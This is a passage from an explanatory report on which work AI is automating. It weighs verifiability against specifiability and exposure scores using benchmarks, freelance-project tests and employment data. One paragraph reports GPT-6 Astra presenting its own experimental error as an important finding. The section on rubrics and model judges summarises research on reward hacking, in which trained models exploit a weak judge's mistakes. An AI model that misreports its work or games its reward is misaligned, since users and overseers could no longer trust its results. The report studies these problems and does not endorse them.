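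| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper to automate | Safe industrial zone: 35 | Runaway risk zone: 25 |
| Cheaper to leave to people | Human artisan zone: 15 | Pure tacit zone: 25 |

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that machines can do minus the share that people can check. Here the gap is only 10 per cent, although 25 per cent of tasks are in the risk zone, because the artisan tasks partly cancel out the risky ones. They acknowledge this and say that the risk zone itself is what matters.

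In this model, Karpathy's kind of verifiability mainly affects the cost to automate. Catalini and colleagues count a fully automatic check, such as a unit test, as part of the machine's work, so the cost to verify covers only what people still have to check. Their theory therefore explains how AI could become very good at a task while buyers still cannot tell good results from bad ones. They expect many companies to use such results anyway because they are so cheap to produce.

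They also argue that automation can make checking more expensive in the long run, because people gain the experience to check work partly by doing it. In the model, experience settles at the share of their time people spend doing or practising the work, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If people spend 40 per cent of their time doing the work and 10 per cent practising, and a tenth of their experience fades each year, experience settles at 5. If machines then do half of the work people were doing, it falls to 3, and every check costs two-thirds more.

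The model isn't based on data, and some of its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions. Catalini and colleagues assume that enough computing power will make any task cheap to automate, while people's ability to check the results remains limited. They also calculate the cost of checking by multiplying the checker's wage by the whole time until the outcome is known, so an investor's adviser could be counted as on duty for ten years. They justify this by saying that the checker is responsible for the result throughout, which is true of some jobs but not most. The distinction between the cost of automating a task and the cost of checking it is more convincing than the prediction that the gap between them must widen.

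### Mathematics, code and games

Mathematics in a formal language meets all of Karpathy's conditions, and AI has advanced very fast there. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two, which are the same model with different safeguards, formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours in pre-release testing. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in enough detail for a program to check every step. Mathematicians had known a proof of this theorem since the 1990s, but it is long and draws on several advanced fields. The model also solved two open problems in black hole physics.

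The same model helped Anthropic's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A migration moves a large program to a different language or system. Migrations are unusually well suited to both training models and using them, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineers can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results.

Games with a clear winner also suit programs that learn, because a computer can restart them at will and always check who won. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. This improvement doesn't show that any company trained its models on the game, as it may have come from more general skills.

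Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested whether models could do the office work of their own employer, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. They used tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work.

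Such results need checking. In one small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, and someone who read only the conclusion might well have believed it.

Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. They had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard for an employee.

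These results fit Karpathy's rule and the older one about equally well. "Clearly defined" work is easier both to specify and to check. Coding and data analysis have both properties, so Epoch's tests can't show which one explains the results.

### Freelance projects that people have to judge

A better test needs work that people can judge but machines can't. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects for *Remote Labor Index*, mostly by paying experienced freelancers for copies of work they had already done. The projects include architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Each has the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. The averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

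An AI agent, a model that can use a computer over many steps, gets the brief and the files. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's. They decide whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues had first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but the checklists often failed, especially for design. An agent could satisfy the listed requirements and still produce work below a professional standard. So these projects lacked the automatic reward that Karpathy's rule requires.

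In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November. That is an increase from 6 projects to about 99 in 13 months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the new model with its predecessor on this and other tests:

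| Test | Kind of work | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 32.4% | 49.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Coding | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research | 52.6% | 74.6% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Knowledge work, scored with a rubric | 61.5% | 66.1% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 17.9% | 41.3% |

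The score for freelance projects rose by 23 percentage points, more than either coding score. A simple version of Karpathy's rule would predict larger gains in coding. But percentage points on different tests are hard to compare, because a small improvement can make many projects acceptable if they were already close. The score on AA-Briefcase, the other test of general office work in the table, rose by less than 5 points.

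The freelance projects are also easier to check than much other work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that involved dealing with people, and work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results. An evaluator could judge the remaining projects fairly quickly. The index therefore measures progress on work that a buyer can easily check, and it provides little evidence about work whose quality becomes clear only after months.

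Skills may also have carried over from more verifiable work. For example, an agent can make an animation or a three-dimensional model by writing code, a skill it can practise against automatic tests. Karpathy allows for this kind of generalization but describes relying on it as keeping one's fingers crossed. If generalization explains most of the rise, it is much more dependable than he suggested.

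Part of the increase came from a better setup. For its July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. The October 2025 agents had less support, so the models themselves improved somewhat less than the scores did.

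The Center for AI Safety also found that projects that took people longer were no harder for the agents. In July, models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they could finish some digital art in minutes. This doesn't fit the pattern that Karpathy's rule suggests, because a computer could plausibly check a transcription by playing it and comparing the sound with the recording, whereas judging art seems to need a person.

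Karpathy named creative work among the tasks that lag behind. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could make and getting, on the first attempt, a video that seemed to him close to expert work. He still finds important gaps, but says they are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. This is one writer's impression of one video, but together with the freelance results, it suggests that whether a task is creative is a poor predictor of whether AI will fail at it.

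A client who wants to save money also has to pay for checking. Suppose an agent's attempt costs c, checking it costs k, and the agent succeeds with probability q. If it fails, the client hires a professional for h. Trying the agent first saves money on average if

c + k < q × h

For an average project, h is $633. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and at its success rate of 15.8 per cent, q × h is only $100. Trying it first would lose money if it used its whole budget, even if checking were free. At a success rate of 41.3 per cent, q × h is $261, which leaves $111 for checking if the agent costs the same. For the median project, h is $200, so the attempt would still cost more than it saved. This assumes that the agent is equally likely to succeed at cheap and expensive projects. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much AI could reduce the cost of all the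 projects, but their formula assumes that the client already knows which attempts succeeded.

### Rubrics and model judges

Developers are trying to train models on more kinds of work by writing better checks. One approach uses a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Another language model scores each attempt against the rubric, and the score serves as the reward. An answer to a medical question, for example, might earn points for naming the likely cause, listing two side effects of the treatment and saying when to go to hospital. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues published an early version of this method as *Rubrics as Rewards*, one of many predecessors cited in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026).

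*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, describes rubrics as useful even where a right answer exists. A check of the final answer would reward a model that reached the correct number through bad reasoning, but a rubric can take points off for the reasoning. One study in the survey found that using rubrics for open-ended questions and automatic checks for the rest worked better than using either alone.

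A judge can also compare two answers instead of scoring each separately. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a judge that does this, adapting its criteria to each pair under a written set of general principles. Comparison may suit work such as essays, where people often find it easier to pick the better of two than to give either a mark.

These methods blur the boundary of Karpathy's category. Logo design is unverifiable if only the client can judge it, but becomes partly verifiable if a model can predict the client's opinion. A task's verifiability then depends on how good the available judges are, and it can change because those judges are learned programs that improve over time. This makes the rule harder to use as a forecast, since someone would first have to predict which kinds of work will get reliable judges.

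Training against an imperfect check can also teach a model to pass the check without doing the work. If the payroll program's tests use only three time cards, an attempt that stores the three expected answers will get full credit even though it can't calculate anyone else's wage. Adding more tests and hiding some of them helps, but a rubric and a model judge allow many more ways to earn undeserved points.

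Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the problem on medical and scientific questions. They trained models with one judge, then had three leading models from different families grade the answers. When the training judge was weak, its rewards rose a lot, but the other judges' scores did not show the same improvement. The trained models increasingly exploited the same few mistakes by the training judge, such as giving full credit for meeting only part of a requirement. In the medical example, an answer might name one side effect and earn the points for two.

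Stronger judges reduced this greatly but did not eliminate it. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem with the rubrics themselves. Answers improved mainly in completeness and in mentioning the items listed in the rubric, while factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality fell. When a rubric gives credit for including something, a model gains little by leaving anything out.

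The Center for AI Safety had similar trouble when it tried to replace its human evaluators. It built an automatic judge that opened and inspected the files, and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on older models. On newer models, the judge passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3 and 8.3 per cent respectively.

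One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can go wrong. The task was to produce a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its three-dimensional model of the room was crude and misshapen. A judge could notice this only by opening the model in the right application and looking at it, which is the kind of computer use that AI agents were still worst at. This supports Catalini and colleagues' warning that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because both may have the same weaknesses.

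Still, a judge doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful. The Center for AI Safety's judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Reinforcement learning depends mostly on which attempts score higher than others, so a judge that scores them all too high could still help train a model. The risk is that the model will learn to produce the kinds of bad work that the judge scores highly.

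### Ordinary programs and clear instructions

Language models have not made hand-written rules obsolete. A model could work out 1,000 pay cheques by itself, but writing a short program or using a spreadsheet is cheaper, and the program will apply the same rules to every worker. The freelance agents also relied on ordinary software, including LibreOffice for documents, Blender for 3D design and Audacity for sound. Programmers wrote the rules in these applications, and the agents decided which functions to use.

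AI can also make it worthwhile to specify more work. If a model can write and maintain a payroll program for a few dollars, the program pays for itself even at a company with 12 workers. It is an ordinary program, which someone can read, test and run again without the language model.

People also still have to say what they want, and they often know more about it than they can put in a brief. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style and asked it for a new graphic. It produced a graph cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple chart. The designer presumably knew what the graphic was for and what readers could ignore, and the examples did not make this clear enough to the model.

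Catalini and colleagues expect companies to organise work so that people decide what to do, machines do it, and people check the result and take responsibility for it. Even formal mathematics needs people before and after the machine's work. A proof checker can confirm that every step in a proof of Fermat's theorem follows from the steps before it, but a person has to make sure that the formal statement being proved means the same thing as the theorem.

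## Which jobs are language models affecting, and what predicts it?

By mid-2026, American employers were hiring fewer young people for the office jobs where language models are most useful, but total employment in those jobs had not fallen. Clerical work has declined more than other white-collar work, much as the 1980s rule might have predicted. Economists usually use exposure scores to measure what AI can do, but these scores have been poor predictors of which occupations would lose workers. Researchers have begun to score tasks for something close to verifiability, but nobody seems to have tested such a score against data on employment or AI use.

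### From routine jobs to professional ones

An exposure score estimates how many of an occupation's tasks a technology could do or speed up. People often misread it as a forecast of job losses. Researchers usually rate tasks individually and average the ratings for each occupation. The tasks mostly come from the list of about 18,000 in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's successor to the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 major studies and found that most relied heavily on O\*NET.

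The best-known early score, from *The Future of Employment* (2013), built on the idea of specifiability. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by whether someone could specify their tasks well enough for a computer to do them, given plenty of data. They then used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702 occupations, based on how much each required dexterity, originality, persuasion and similar qualities. They concluded that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. The risk was generally highest in low-paid jobs.

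Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock (2018) recruited people online to rate how suitable work activities were for machine learning. Their criteria included clear feedback, so part of Karpathy's idea was in use seven years before his post. Michael Webb (2020) compared AI patents with job descriptions by looking for verb-noun pairs that appeared in both, such as "diagnose disease". He found that patents for AI matched well-paid jobs, while patents for robots matched low-paid ones.

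Kim, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, also matched tasks to patents from 2015 to 2019. Patents that built on existing technology mostly matched predictable, physical tasks, while patents that broke with it matched mental tasks more often. They also link the second group to unpredictable tasks, but that result could be due to chance.

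Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2023) created the score that most later studies use. Their raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. They labeled each task by whether the model could do this alone, only with extra software, or not at all. Suppose a clerk has ten equally important tasks, of which three get the first label, four the second and three the third. Counting only the first group gives a score of 0.3. Adding the second group at half weight gives 0.5, and at full weight 0.7. The half-weight version, which they call β, is the most popular. The weight is a choice rather than an empirical quantity, as *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) points out about a similar weight in its own index.

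Exposure ratings also depend on the rater. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, cite a test in which three language models applied these instructions to the same tasks. The models agreed on only 57 to 73 per cent of the labels, and their average exposure ratings ranged from 0.14 to 0.51.

Eloundou's raters didn't have to consider whether a task was routine. Reconciling a bank statement and drafting a legal argument both count as exposed if a model can save half the time. This is the main reason the most exposed jobs have changed since the 1980s. Routine jobs then were mostly in the middle of the pay scale, whereas Eloundou's scores are highest for writers, analysts and software developers. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared six scores with one of their own and found that those published since 2020 rise with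 pay and job complexity.

In March 2026, Karpathy published exposure scores for every American occupation, which he had an AI rate from 0 to 10 (Ma, 2026, *An OpenAI cofounder ‘vibe coded’ an analysis*). Jobs paying over $100,000 a year averaged 6.7, and those paying under $35,000 averaged 3.4. Software developers and paralegals got 9, and roofers got 1. Karpathy took the data down the same weekend, saying that it had been a two-hour project and that people had "wildly misinterpreted" it. He did not explain how to interpret the scores correctly, but the obvious mistake would be to treat a 9 as a prediction that the job will disappear.

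### A score for verifiability

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have come closest to quantifying Karpathy's proposal. They had a language model rate how feasible it would be to train an AI on each of 17,951 tasks by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards). Tasks that need a body got zero. The model rated every other task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, including how reliably someone can verify the result, how easily a computer can simulate the setting, and how soon feedback arrives. The eight dimensions cover Karpathy's three conditions and add a few more, such as whether software can operate the necessary tools.

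If the average of the eight ratings is S, the task's score is

(S − 1) / 9 × 100

A task with an average rating of 7 scores 67. If six of an occupation's ten equally important tasks score 67 and the other four are physical, the occupation scores 40.

The highest-scoring occupations would have looked familiar in 1980:

| Occupation | Score |
|---|---:|
| Data entry keyers | 76.1 |
| Proofreaders and copy markers | 75.5 |
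| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 75.2 |
| Order clerks | 74.3 |
| Statistical assistants | 72.0 |
| Travel agents | 71.6 |
| Tax preparers | 70.9 |

This makes sense because most specifiable tasks are also verifiable, but the overlap makes the two properties hard to tell apart. If payroll clerks lose their jobs in the next few years, both Karpathy's old rule and his new one will have predicted it.

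The predictions differ more in other groups. Computer and mathematical occupations have the highest average score, at 56, just ahead of office and administrative support at 53. The score rises with pay from 34 in the lowest-paid tenth of jobs to 43 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39 in the highest-paid tenth. Executives score lowest of any seniority level, because a chief executive's decisions are hard to simulate and people disagree about whether they were good.

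Across all occupations, the new score has a correlation of 0.91 with Eloundou's, mostly because both scores are low for physical work, which language models can't do. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave out physical tasks, the correlation falls to 0.38, and the correlation with the version that people rated is slightly negative (−0.10). Within office work, then, the two scores measure different things. Writers and physicists score high on exposure but lower on feasibility of training, since a model can save them time but their results are hard to check. The reverse is true of air traffic controllers and power plant operators, who handle little text but whose instruments record the outcome of each action immediately.

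Some results are harder to believe. Mental health counsellors, for example, score slightly above the median, although the instructions to the model give psychotherapy as an example of work whose results professionals dispute. This may be because many physical jobs score near zero, which lowers the median. Two other language models gave nearly the same rankings, but models trained on similar text could easily make the same mistakes.

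The bigger gap is that this score has not been compared with actual automation, which Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink call a natural next step. They also say that the score shows where training is feasible, and that wages and the cost of building the training environment will affect when companies use that training.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to a test against employment data. It scores 19,265 task statements by how much they involve carrying out work rather than judging it. White-collar occupations with a lot of execution grew more slowly in every period since 2012, but the gap did not widen after 2022, as we would expect if language models were the cause. A second measure, based on human ratings, predicted employment growth better than the execution score did. Execution also differs from verifiability, since writing a novel is execution but no computer can reliably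 grade the result.

### What people hand over to AI

Data on actual use avoid some of the guesswork about what AI could do. Anthropic publishes an index that matches conversations with its model Claude to O\*NET tasks. The June 2026 edition also labels what each conversation produced, and reports chats and agent sessions separately from Claude's use in other companies' software.

Anthropic's related measure, observed exposure, counts a task only if Eloundou's raters considered it feasible and people brought it to Claude at least 100 times in the sample. A task scores 0.5 if users always worked through it with Claude, 1 if they always handed it over completely, and something in between if they did some of each. Steele and Cruz report that the average occupation scored only 0.08 in late 2025 and the highest 0.73. By contrast, Eloundou's score implies that language models could help with 94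 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematics and 90 per cent in office and administrative work. Claude is only one product, so the true gap is smaller, but people evidently weren't yet using models for most of the tasks that models could speed up.

Exposure scores also only weakly predict which of those tasks people bring to language models. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) compares a country-by-country exposure score for each activity with that activity's share of the country's Claude use. Countries where an activity is more exposed devote a somewhat larger share of their Claude use to it. However, the score explains little of the variation, and the estimates become imprecise when heavily used activities are given more weight.

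Another source is the "skills" that programmers share on GitHub. A skill is a file of instructions for an AI agent on how to do a particular task. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) matches these files to O\*NET tasks and finds them for nearly the full range of occupations, from routine to highly specialised work. The contributors are mostly technically sophisticated early adopters, and sharing a file doesn't show that anyone relies on it. Writing these files brings back part of the old programmer's job, which was to write down procedures for a machine. People now do this in ordinary language, and the model can fill in steps they leave out.

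A task's place in the workflow also seems to affect whether people hand it to AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people often ask AI to do several steps in a row and check only the final result.

Suppose a data scientist has to analyse some figures and then write a report. The analysis takes 22 minutes by hand and the report an hour. Checking the AI's work takes 20 minutes, and if the work is wrong the data scientist asks again. The AI gets the analysis right 80 per cent of the time and the report 90 per cent of the time.

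- If the AI does only the analysis, checking takes 20 / 0.8 = 25 minutes on average, so it's quicker to do it by hand.
- If the AI does only the report, checking takes 20 / 0.9, or about 22 minutes. With the analysis done by hand, the total is 44 minutes.
- If the AI does both and the data scientist checks only the report, the total is 20 / (0.8 × 0.9), or about 28 minutes.

The data scientist would have had to check the report anyway, so the AI should do the analysis, even though a person would do it faster as a separate task.

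To test this, Demirer and colleagues needed the order in which people do their tasks, which O\*NET doesn't record. They used a library of business processes that practitioners had documented step by step, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. In both, the steps that people gave to AI sat next to each other more often than they would by chance. Similar steps were more likely to go to AI in workflows where the neighbouring steps did too. When the exposed steps were scattered through a workflow, AI did fewer of them.

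This could partly reflect something simpler, such as some departments being keener on AI than others. The finding also comes from early data on how people used Claude. But if it holds up, it complicates any rule for judging tasks one at a time. A step in the middle of a chain doesn't have to be easy to check, as long as somebody can check the end product and an error in the middle would show up there. Often it wouldn't, because a well-written report can hide a bad analysis.

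### Fewer jobs for young workers

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, and divided occupations into fifths by β score.

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment in these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). The gap has grown from 15 per cent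 in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

The exposed jobs lost young people through slower hiring rather than layoffs. Separations fell at least as much there as in the least exposed jobs. By contrast, many operators lost their jobs when telephone exchanges were automated. Growth in the less exposed occupations has so far offset most of the decline, leaving total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds about 2 per cent lower.

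Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work with it. The decline was concentrated in the first group. Each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among the youngest workers, and the difference was smaller for older workers. Working with Claude had no such association. This suggests that how people use AI may matter more than how exposed their tasks are, although people may simply hand over more tasks in occupations that were already declining.

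They also tried to separate book knowledge from knowledge that comes with experience. Entry-level jobs grew more slowly where book knowledge mattered more, and experienced workers' jobs grew faster where experience mattered more. The measure of book knowledge relies largely on how much formal education a job requires, so a physicist would score high and a payroll clerk low. It therefore doesn't measure specifiability, although the distinction sounds like Polanyi's. The result for young workers also disappears once the comparison accounts for education.

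Companies describe the same pattern. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 customers that use Claude, hardly a typical group of firms, reports few layoffs but less hiring. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that junior technical positions had become a smaller share of Anthropic's own hiring. In August 2026, its AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Its hiring managers increasingly looked for judgement and independence.

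*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports an experiment with firms that needed extra capacity for a hypothetical task. The researchers randomly assigned each firm a description of a complex or a simple task, and managers said how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. Managers were less willing to choose AI because of the task's complexity. The random assignment makes this result useful, but the experiment measures what managers say they would do. It also doesn't directly support verifiability as a predictor, since a simple task may be easier to specify, to check or both.

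### Interest rates, remote work and other causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and many technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic then stopped. Employers were also getting used to remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. Students who spent part of their education at home may also have been less well prepared.

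The table shows how the gap for 22- to 25-year-olds changes when the comparison accounts for such differences between occupations. It covers firms that were in the data from 2018 on.

| Taken into account | Growth in the most exposed fifth minus growth in the least exposed, percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
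| All three | −8 |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference to the result. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from earlier rate changes, which mainly affected industries that produce goods, so the test may miss what happened in offices. Still, the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising. Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms hardly changes the result either.

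Education weakens the result more. Controlling for it halves the gap, and controlling for all three factors leaves an estimate that is no longer clearly different from zero. It isn't clear how to interpret this. If AI is replacing the work people go to college to do, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. If graduates were struggling for other reasons, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth.

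Timing raises further doubts. Frank, Sabet and colleagues argue that *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). In the payroll data, the most exposed jobs for young people gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then lost about 30. Some of that loss was the end of a temporary boom. But the boom had disappeared by November 2022, and the exposed jobs have since fallen about 17 points below where they stood before the pandemic, so a return to normal can't be the whole explanation.

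Offshoring is another possible cause, as it was for data entry. Employers can send much of the work that suits a language model to a cheaper country instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same gap among jobs that can't be done remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist, so offshoring probably doesn't explain all of it. But they have no direct data on work going abroad.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. The Census Bureau's large household survey shows a gap of 2 points between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024, and the true figure could be zero. The payroll data show a gap of 13 points for a comparable period. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of 21 and 23 points. The 19 per cent shortfall therefore probably describes large firms' office jobs reasonably well, but not the whole economy.

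Steele and Cruz describe a study of nearly 22,000 firms that points the other way. The firms spending the most on AI, only about $33 per employee a month, increased their headcount by 10.2 per cent in the two years after they started, mainly in entry-level roles. Steele and Cruz doubt that so little spending on software could cause that much hiring, and it seems more likely that firms with plans to grow were also more willing to buy AI.

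### Which occupations have lost workers?

Gad Levanon, a labour economist, tested exposure scores against employment among workers of all ages. He used federal data from about 1.1 million workplaces and compared 2015–19 with 2023–25. He measured how much faster or slower each occupation grew than the average job, after adjusting for the industries that employed it. Because the figures are relative to the average, an occupation just below zero may still have grown, but the figure of −4.2 per cent a year for customer service representatives almost certainly means that their employment fell.

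Levanon found a correlation of +0.05 between growth and Eloundou's score across 29 groups of white-collar occupations. For another popular score, by Edward Felten and colleagues, it was +0.28. If exposed jobs were shrinking, both correlations should have been clearly negative. But the scores had no detectable relationship with growth, since with only 29 groups, a correlation of 0.28 could easily be chance. Levanon's description of the actual order as "close to inverted" is therefore too strong.

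Clerical work fell furthest. Information and record clerks went from growing slightly faster than average to shrinking by 4.4 per cent a year, and bookkeeping clerks also went from growth to decline. Growth rose from 1.6 to 2.9 per cent for engineers and from 2.0 to 4.1 per cent for life scientists. Levanon thinks the difference depends on "codifiability", or how completely a job can be reduced to a specified and verifiable process. He also considers what remains once the codifiable tasks are gone, which is little for a records clerk, while a manager still has to persuade people and take responsibility.

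This combines Karpathy's two rules with the point about bundled tasks, and it fits the broad pattern well. But Levanon hasn't scored jobs for codifiability, and he developed the idea after seeing which jobs had declined. General office clerks, who ought to be at risk, barely changed, and secretaries improved from −2.5 to +0.9 per cent a year. Levanon suggests that earlier computers had already taken over their codifiable tasks, but admits that he came up with this explanation after the fact.

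A reader of Levanon's article raised the good objection that companies hired too many customer service and office staff between 2020 and 2022 and would have cut back anyway, and that blaming AI sounds better to a board than admitting to a hiring mistake. Levanon's method can't separate the effects of AI from those of overhiring, and he doesn't claim to have shown that generative AI in particular was responsible. His data also contain little from 2025 and nothing from 2026, because each year's figures pool three years of surveys.

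His results are hard to reconcile with the payroll study, which found almost no gap among older workers. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that employment of older customer service representatives in those data held steady or grew. The discrepancy may be partly because Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed only firms that survived throughout, most of them large. Such firms grow faster than the economy as a whole, so the study could miss losses elsewhere.

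### Five occupations compared

The table compares the predictors. The second column is the risk that Frey and Osborne published in 2013, the closest thing to a specifiability score from before language models. The third is a rough judgement based on Karpathy's conditions. The growth rates are Levanon's, for 2023–25.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's risk | Can a computer check the work? | Exposure to language models | What has happened |
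|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 98% | Mostly | High | Decline, after growth in 2015–19 |
| Customer service agents | 55% | Partly | High | −4.2% a year, after +3.2% |
| Translators | 38% | Partly | High | Decline |
| Software developers | 4% | Mostly | Very high | About +2% a year, but fewer young developers |
| Lawyers | 4% | Rarely | Scores disagree | +2.5% a year, after +1.8% |

The oldest score, from 2013, does best. Of the five occupations, the three it rated most at risk are the three that declined. This would happen by chance one time in ten, so it is not strong evidence. The same score put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk, and 13 years later nowhere near that many have disappeared. As in the 1980s, specifiability seems to be a better guide to which jobs will do relatively badly than to how many will disappear.

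Translators are hard to explain this way. Programmers spent decades trying to write rules for translation, with limited success, and current systems learned from examples instead. Levanon counts translation as codifiable because a client can specify the output and judge it, but the 1980s claim was about specifying the method. A client who asks for "the same contract in German" has specified the result without explaining how to produce it. Karpathy's original test was whether the work follows a rote procedure that is easy to state, and by that test translators should have been safe.

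Translation isn't clear evidence for verifiability either. A computer can compare a practice translation with one that a professional has already made, so a model can be trained to translate. But a client who needs a translator usually can't read one of the two languages, so they can't check the finished work. Demand for translators fell anyway. Either clients care less about checking than the theory implies, or they have found machine translation good enough to use unchecked. The federal data also leave out freelancers, who do much of this work, so the decline could be partly a move to self-employment.

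Software development is the most important test of the new rule because programs are easy to check automatically and AI has become very good at writing them. The number of developers grew, contrary to the prediction that the most verifiable jobs would shrink first. The rule seems to fit parts of the occupation better. Federal statistics separately count computer programmers, who write code to somebody else's design, and their numbers fell, though partly because employers changed job titles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a large decline among young developers. It seems plausible that AI took over the coding while cheaper software increased demand for people to decide what to build, but neither source measures this.

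Lawyers fit both of Karpathy's rules. Few legal arguments follow a rote procedure, and a contract's defects may not show until the parties fall out years later. Catalini and colleagues predict that long delays like this will protect a job, but that degrees and licences won't. They contrast a junior analyst's market research, which someone can check almost at once, with a venture capitalist's bet on a new company, which may take ten years to prove right or wrong. Lawyers are among the most exposed occupations on Felten's exposure score, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues list them among jobs with relatively low exposure on Eloundou's.

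All three predictors give the same result for bookkeepers, so the decline in bookkeeping jobs doesn't help us choose between the predictors. Customer service is more informative, because its predicted risk was only middling under both specifiability and verifiability. A computer can record whether a customer hung up or called again more easily than it can check whether the answer was right, and a company may be content with records of hang-ups and repeat calls.

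Levanon expects the numbers of claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators to start declining within two to three years. In the 2025 data, they were still growing or roughly flat. Workers in all three jobs follow procedures that someone could largely write down, and they produce figures that someone else can check. Because Levanon made these forecasts in advance, the outcome will be harder to explain away. A decline would support codifiability as a predictor, but it still wouldn't be clear whether it mattered more that the procedures could be written down or that the figures could be checked.
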